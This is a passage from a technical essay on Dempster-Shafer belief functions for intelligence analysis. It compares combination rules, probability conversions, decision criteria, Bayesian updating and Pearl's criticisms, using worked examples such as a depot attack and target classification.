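In his example with three possible attacks, Dempster's and Smets's rules slightly favour the second attack, the disjunctive rule slightly favours the first, and Yager's gives a tie. The gaps are about 0.01, and he accepts that they may not be significant.

Asking about the frame first is sensible, because no rule can produce an answer that is not on the list. The second question does not work for human sources, because almost any file contains a report that might be unreliable. Nearly every case would therefore go to the disjunctive rule, which left the depot file with no information. That rule also requires at least one source to be reliable, which is a different condition from at least one being unreliable. The protocol reaches Dempster's rule only when κ is zero, and Smets's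 and Yager's rules then give the same result.

A better procedure is to remove duplicate reports and look for a cause of the conflict, then ask his first question, and then choose a combination method based on that cause.

| What the analyst has found | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| The frame may be incomplete, but no missing answer is known | Use Smets's rule and report the mass on ∅ |
| The frame lacked a known answer | Add it, reread the reports, use Dempster's rule |
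| The reports concern different events | Separate them, use Dempster's rule within each group |
| One source is less reliable than she thought | Discount that source, use Dempster's rule |
| The masses are too high for a whole class of reports | Lower them all, use Dempster's rule |
| One of two clashing sources is wrong, and she cannot tell which | Use the mixed rule, or model the sources explicitly |
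| She knows only that at least one source is right | Use the disjunctive rule on the undiscounted reports |
| Only one report is about this case, and she cannot tell which | Average the reports |
| The cause is unknown | Use Yager's rule after all the reports are in, and state κ separately |

The table has no row for PCR because none of these findings would justify dividing the conflict according to each source's confidence. PCR is an option for sensors when past data show that it works.

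El-Mahassni suggests comparing the open-world and closed-world results when the analyst is unsure about the frame. The same comparison is useful whenever two rows both seem possible. For the depot, nobody yet knows why source 3 disagrees, so the last row applies. The analyst would report 0.30 for B, 0.14 for "A or B" and 0.06 for C, with 0.06 uncommitted and 0.44 in dispute.

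## Reaching a judgement, and comparing it with a Bayesian one

Yager's rule left 0.44 of the depot mass in dispute. If the analyst is satisfied that each source's number is the chance that the source is right, she can use Dempster's rule instead. This gives each group an interval from its belief to its plausibility.

| Group | Belief | Plausibility | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
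| B | 0.536 | 0.893 | 0.357 |
| C | 0.107 | 0.214 | 0.107 |

The belief in B is higher than the plausibility of either A or C, so B ranks first however the analyst divides the mass on {A, B} and Θ. The intervals do not determine which ranks second. If all the mass that A and B could share goes to B, A has none and ranks below C, but if that mass goes to A, A ranks well above C.

The width is the mass that could still count either for a group or against it. It is calculated as if every mass were correct, so it is not a margin of error. If the correct figure for source 2 were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the belief in B would fall to 0.43, below the bottom of the interval. A narrow interval also does not prove that the evidence is good. Combining the opinions of Zadeh's two doctors gave the tumour a belief and a plausibility of 1, and so a width of zero, although the doctors contradicted each other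 almost completely.

### Two conversions to probability

A commander choosing between operations may need a single number for each group. The **pignistic probability** (from the Latin for a bet) shares each mass equally among the members of its subset:

BetP(x) = Σ m(X) / |X|, summing over all X that contain x.

The **plausibility transformation** is the rescaling that Voorbraak used to simplify mass assignments:

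P(x) = Pl({x}) / Σ Pl({y}), summing over all single answers y.

| Group | Pignistic probability | Plausibility transformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.25/2 + 0.107/3 = 0.161 | 0.357/1.464 = 0.244 |
| B | 0.536 + 0.25/2 + 0.107/3 = 0.696 | 0.893/1.464 = 0.610 |
| C | 0.107 + 0.107/3 = 0.143 | 0.214/1.464 = 0.146 |

A does better under the plausibility transformation because the 0.25 on {A, B} counts in full for both A and B before the rescaling.

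Smets wanted people to reason with masses and convert them to probabilities only when they had to act. Denœux (2018) sets out Smets's argument in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*. Someone whose bets do not follow a probability distribution can accept a set of bets that loses whatever happens, so decisions need probabilities. If a coin toss will decide which of two files applies, the right conversion should give the same answer whether one converts each file and averages the results or averages the masses and then converts. Only the pignistic conversion always meets this requirement. Smets (2005) argues that anyone who accepts expected utility theory, which ranks actions by the average value of their outcomes, must also accept the requirement.

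*On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models* (Cobb and Shenoy, 2003) defends the plausibility transformation. It discusses a case in which a mafia boss tosses a fair coin to choose a killer. Heads means Mary, and tails means Peter or Paul, but nobody knows how the boss chooses between the two men. The masses are 0.5 on {Mary} and 0.5 on {Peter, Paul}. The pignistic probabilities are 0.5 for Mary and 0.25 for each man, while the plausibility transformation gives each of the three 1/3.

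The 1/3 for Mary is hard to accept, since the coin gives her a chance of 0.5. Anyone who knew about the coin could bet on her at odds based on 1/3 and win in the long run. Cobb and Shenoy reply that pignistic odds of 2 to 1 on Mary against Peter also lose money if the boss always prefers Peter. But an opponent would have to know the boss's habits to exploit those odds, whereas exploiting the 1/3 requires only knowing about the coin, which the bettor already does.

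Their better argument is about updating. If Peter turns out to have an alibi, Dempster's rule moves the 0.5 on {Peter, Paul} to Paul, so he and Mary have 0.5 each. The plausibility transformation gives this result whether the investigator converts before or after learning of the alibi. If she converts to pignistic probabilities before applying Bayes' rule, she gets 2/3 for Mary and 1/3 for Paul.

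The right answer depends on what the alibi shows. If the boss knew beforehand that Peter was unavailable, tails could only mean Paul, and 0.5 is correct. If the boss could have sent Peter and the alibi shows only that he did not, Mary's chance is above 0.5 unless the boss would never have picked Peter.

Smets avoids this problem by converting masses to probabilities only after all the evidence has been combined. Cobb and Shenoy object that people alternate between deciding and learning, so there may never be a final step at which to convert. In the depot example the order makes little difference. If the analyst learns that A's fighters were elsewhere, the pignistic probability of B is 0.84 if she converts after learning this and 0.83 if she converted before.

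The plausibility transformation works less well with large subsets. In an example from Smets, an assignment over 70 answers puts 0.30 on the first answer, 0.01 on the second and 0.69 on the set of answers 2 to 70. The first answer's belief, plausibility and pignistic probability are all 0.30. The plausibility transformation gives it 0.006, because the 0.69 counts in full for each of the other 69 answers. Cobb and Shenoy point out that 500 independent copies of this evidence, combined by Dempster's rule, would make the second answer almost certain, but the analyst has only one copy.

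The pignistic probability is the better default for making decisions. Denœux considers the plausibility transformation suitable for approximating masses with probabilities but knows of no argument for basing decisions on it.

Both conversions depend on how finely the analyst divides the answers. If she lists C's northern and southern wings separately, the pignistic probability of A falls from 0.161 to 0.152 and that of C as a whole rises from 0.143 to 0.161, so C overtakes A. The plausibility transformation also reverses their order, giving 0.213 for A and 0.255 for C. The intervals for A and C do not change. Denœux calls the choice of list for the pignistic conversion a critical and often overlooked step.

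Some other conversions are riskier. The Defence Science and Technology Group applied four of them to the same masses for a target that could be friendly, hostile or neutral.

| Conversion | Friendly | Hostile | Neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pignistic | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Plausibility transformation | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Aggregate uncertainty (as even as possible) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
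| Generalised pignistic | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

The generalised pignistic conversion divides shared mass among the answers roughly in proportion to the mass each has on its own. Here only "hostile" had any mass of its own, so it received nearly all the mass it shared with the others. A system that declares a target's identity when its probability passes 0.5 would declare this target hostile under this conversion and make no declaration under the others, although the belief in "hostile" is only 0.08.

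### A decision that depends on the method

Suppose that if A attacked the depot, it will attack again from a known warehouse unless the army searches the warehouse first. If B or C is guilty, the warehouse is harmless. A second attack would mean a loss of 10 units, and a search means a loss of 2. The search is worthwhile if the probability that A is guilty is above 0.2, a threshold that lies between the two converted values.

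The analyst can also decide without converting the masses. For each action, she takes the worst value within each subset, or the best, and averages over the masses:

Lower expected value = Σ m(X) × (worst value in X)

Upper expected value = Σ m(X) × (best value in X).

Without a search, the value is −10 if A is guilty and 0 otherwise. The subsets that contain A have a total mass of 0.357, so the lower expected value is −3.57 and the upper is 0.

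| Method | Expected loss without a search | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper expected value | 0 | no search |
| Pignistic probability | 1.61 | no search |
| Plausibility transformation | 2.44 | search |
| Lower expected value | 3.57 | search |

The Hurwicz criterion is a compromise between deciding cautiously by the lower value and optimistically by the upper value. It gives the lower value a weight α and the upper value 1 − α, and it favours searching when α is above 0.56. Another method compares regrets, where an action's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best one available. Averaging the largest regret in each subset gives 2.00 for searching and 2.86 for not searching, so this method also favours searching.

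It makes sense to calculate the lower and upper values first. If the search cost 4 units, it would not be worthwhile under any method in the table, and nobody would need to argue about conversions. At a cost of 2, the evidence leaves the choice open. The analyst should tell the commander this, because he should decide how much risk to accept, and that decision should not depend on which formula she uses.

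The methods often agree. Denœux compares four shares under three economic scenarios, and the same share has the highest lower, upper and pignistic expected values and the lowest expected regret. Unlike the pignistic value, the lower and upper values stay the same when the analyst splits one possible answer into two.

### Wording the judgement

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for US agencies, links likelihood terms to ranges of probability.

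| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

B is "likely" under both conversions, and C is "very unlikely" under both. A is "very unlikely" under one (0.161) and "unlikely" under the other (0.244). The analyst should not look up beliefs in this table, because A's belief of 0 would come out as "almost no chance" even though no report counts against A alone.

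How she treats the conflict can matter more than the conversion. Under Yager's rule the pignistic probability of B is 0.54, and "likely" becomes "roughly even chance". A reader who sees only the word "likely" cannot tell that it depends on discarding 0.44 of the mass. The directive tells analysts to keep likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, and the same practice suits ignorance and conflict:

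> Group B likely carried out the attack. Just over a third of our belief does not distinguish B from A, and no report points to A alone. One source names C, which contradicts the other two reports. The conflict is 0.44, and we have not found its cause. If the cause makes the conflicting reports worthless, there is only a roughly even chance that B was responsible.

The analyst can put the intervals and the name of the combination rule in a note for readers who want to check the calculation.

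### The same reports under Bayes' rule

A Bayesian analyst needs a prior probability for each group and the likelihood of each report if that group is guilty. Only the ratios between likelihoods matter, so the analyst can use the plausibilities from each report as the likelihoods.

| Group | Likelihoods of reports 1, 2 and 3 | Product | Result with equal priors | Result with priors of 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |
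| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.244 | 0.654 |
| B | 1 × 1 × 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.610 | 0.234 |
| C | 0.3 × 0.4 × 1 | 0.12 | 0.146 | 0.112 |

Equal priors give exactly the same result as the plausibility transformation. If A starts as the most likely attacker, with a prior of 0.7, it remains the leading suspect, with a posterior of 0.654. This is far above its plausibility of 0.357, so the intervals do not contain every probability that a reasonable Bayesian might reach.

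An analyst can combine the reports and give intervals without a prior. But if she then uses the plausibility transformation, she gets the same answer as a Bayesian who considers the groups equally likely. If she knows that A carries out 70% of such raids and leaves this out, she is ignoring evidence. She can enter the groups' shares of such raids as a fourth assignment, with 0.7 on {A}, 0.1 on {B} and 0.2 on {C}, and Dempster's rule then gives the same figures as the last column.

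She can also report how strong a prior would have to be to change the result. The products show that B leads A unless A was more than 2.5 times as likely as B beforehand (0.50/0.20), and leads C unless C was more than 4.2 times as likely. Readers can then apply their own priors for the three groups.

The likelihood of 0.4 for report 2 also rests on the assumption that source 2, if unreliable, would have said "B" whoever was guilty. If he would instead have named one of the three groups at random, the likelihood of "B" is 0.6 + 0.4/3 = 0.73 when B is guilty and 0.4/3 = 0.13 when it is not, so the ratio of the second to the first is 0.18. Treating all three sources this way, with an unreliable guard picking a pair at random, raises the probability that B is guilty to 0.79 with equal priors.

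Sometimes the reports already include a prior, and Dempster's rule then counts it twice, as it did with C's share of raids in the variant of Zadeh's example. *Why Dempster's fusion rule is not a generalization of Bayes fusion rule* argues that the two rules agree only when all the assignments are ordinary probability distributions and the prior is uniform or vacuous.

Double counting is a sound objection to combining finished assessments, but it does not apply if the analyst enters the prior once and the reports separately.

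### Pearl's criticisms and the replies

Pearl, in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, finds that belief functions have difficulty representing incomplete knowledge, updating beliefs and pooling evidence. He is especially critical of the usual way of encoding if-then rules. In Pichon's example, the rule "if the enemy attacks at dawn, the target is a base" has a mass of 0.7. If the target turns out to be a city, the rule produces a belief of 0.7 that the attack did not come at dawn. But suppose 0.7 is the proportion of dawn attacks that hit bases, and 70% of attacks at other times also hit bases. Then learning that the target is a city gives no information about the time of the attack.

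The encoding would be correct if 0.7 were the chance that a captured order is genuine, and if the order forbade dawn attacks on anything except bases. The meaning of the mass therefore depends on where the number came from. *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* (1992) identifies this as a central point of the dispute. It accepts Pearl's argument under his assumptions, but questions whether an uncertainty method must always give numbers the same meaning however people obtained them.

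Pearl also relies on what he calls the sandwich principle, which says that if either of two answers would raise a person's belief, the belief should already be higher before the person asks. The prisoner who asked his jailer for a name violated it, since either name raised his belief that he would die. Shafer replies that the principle is convincing only if the person knows in advance that one of the two answers will come, and that sets of probability distributions violate it too. An analyst does sometimes know the possible answers, for instance when she asks an informant a yes-or-no question. If both answers would move her belief the same way, she should find out why before she asks.

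Shafer argues that there is often no correct frequency to use as a prior. Pearl might be able to guess the burglary rate in Los Angeles, but he could infer little from it about the chance of a burglary at his own house on a particular sunny afternoon. Likewise, A's 70% share of raids may come from a list that includes few night attacks and no depots.

Belief functions have an advantage here. The analyst can discount the shares by 0.5 before combining them with the reports, which gives A an interval of 0.18 to 0.44 and B an interval of 0.45 to 0.71. A Bayesian can also weaken a doubtful prior by mixing it with another, but has to specify that second prior. An equal mixture with the uniform prior gives A a probability of 0.42 and B a probability of 0.44.

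Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat defend the theory as a part of ordinary probability. As Shafer explains, their model assigns joint probabilities to a source's reliability, his statement and the true answer. The belief in a proposition is the probability, given what the source said, that his statement and his reliability together prove it. A proposition proved in this way is true, so the belief is a lower bound on its probability. Shafer's objection to the extra probabilities in Ruspini's model also applies to this one.

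This lower bound seems to contradict the depot calculation, where a prior of 0.1 left B at 0.234 despite a belief of 0.536. The difference lies in when the analyst judges the source. In the model of Ruspini and his colleagues, the 0.6 for source 2 is his reliability after he has accused B. In the Bayesian calculation it is his reliability beforehand, and an improbable accusation reduces it. If B had a 0.1 chance of being guilty and an unreliable source would have said "B" anyway, the chance that source 2 is reliable falls to

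(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.13.

Shafer kept Betty's reliability at 0.9 after she told him about the tree, which is reasonable for an ordinary claim. But if the analyst would trust an informant less for naming an unlikely culprit, the analyst has some prior knowledge about the possible culprits and should include it in the analysis.

Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* calls for extensive theoretical and experimental studies before anyone can apply belief functions safely. However, in a 1999 mailing-list message, he wrote that interpreting belief as the probability that the evidence proves a proposition had resolved his difficulties and helped him see where the theory would be useful.

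### Comparisons on targets and threats

*An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017) studied a possible decision aid for Australian warships. An **evidential network** is a diagram of linked questions in which each link carries a mass assignment instead of a table of conditional probabilities. The threat from an approaching aircraft or missile depends on its proximity, capability and intent. These in turn depend on evidence such as speed, weapon range or whether the target's fire control radar is active. The program combines the masses through the network and converts the result to pignistic probabilities so officers can rank the threats.

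Hammond concludes that this approach is more likely than the alternatives to give realistic priorities, because it can represent uncertainty and ignorance. Its main drawback is significantly more complex mathematics. He adapted a program that others had used only for air threats, and it still needed work before operators could use it easily.

He prefers the network because of what it can represent, which does not show that it ranks threats more accurately. Pearl's warning about if-then rules is also relevant, because the network uses them. Priors matter too. Hammond cites the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 as the kind of mistake that correct identification should prevent. In a busy civil air corridor, the fact that most aircraft are airliners is important evidence, and a network that starts from ignorance will not account for it unless somebody enters it.

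Cobb and Shenoy draw both a Bayesian network and a belief-function network for a similar anti-aircraft problem and consider the two methods roughly equal in expressive power. They also examine a case from Delmotte and Smets in which 30 sensors classify a target as friend or foe. The high-quality sensors work with probability 0.99 and the low-quality ones with probability 0.90.

| Sensors | Reading "friend" | Reading "foe" |
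| --- | --- | --- |
| High quality | 10 | 1 |
| Low quality | 1 | 18 |

Dempster's rule gives "friend" a belief of 0.91. Converting each reading to pignistic probabilities first and then multiplying gives "foe" 0.92. Cobb and Shenoy rightly conclude from this reversal that the pignistic conversion is inconsistent with Dempster's rule. But a Bayesian with equal priors would also get 0.92 for "foe" if a broken sensor showed either reading at random, and 0.91 for "friend" if a broken sensor would have shown the same reading whatever the target was. The engineers who maintain the sensors could probably say which assumption is more accurate.

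They should also check the stated failure rates. Only about one part in 10²⁰ of the mass is left after discarding the contradictions between these sensors, so those rates are almost certainly wrong and neither answer is safe to act on.

Comparisons that record only which answer each method ranks highest can hide differences like those in the warehouse decision. Tammet and colleagues prove that four common ways of combining two numerical reports always lead to the same yes-or-no decision at a threshold of 0.5, although their probabilities can differ widely. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the average is 0.55, while the evidence-combining rule from MYCIN, an early medical expert system, gives 0.71. Someone who acts only when the probability reaches 0.6 would act on the second result but not the first.
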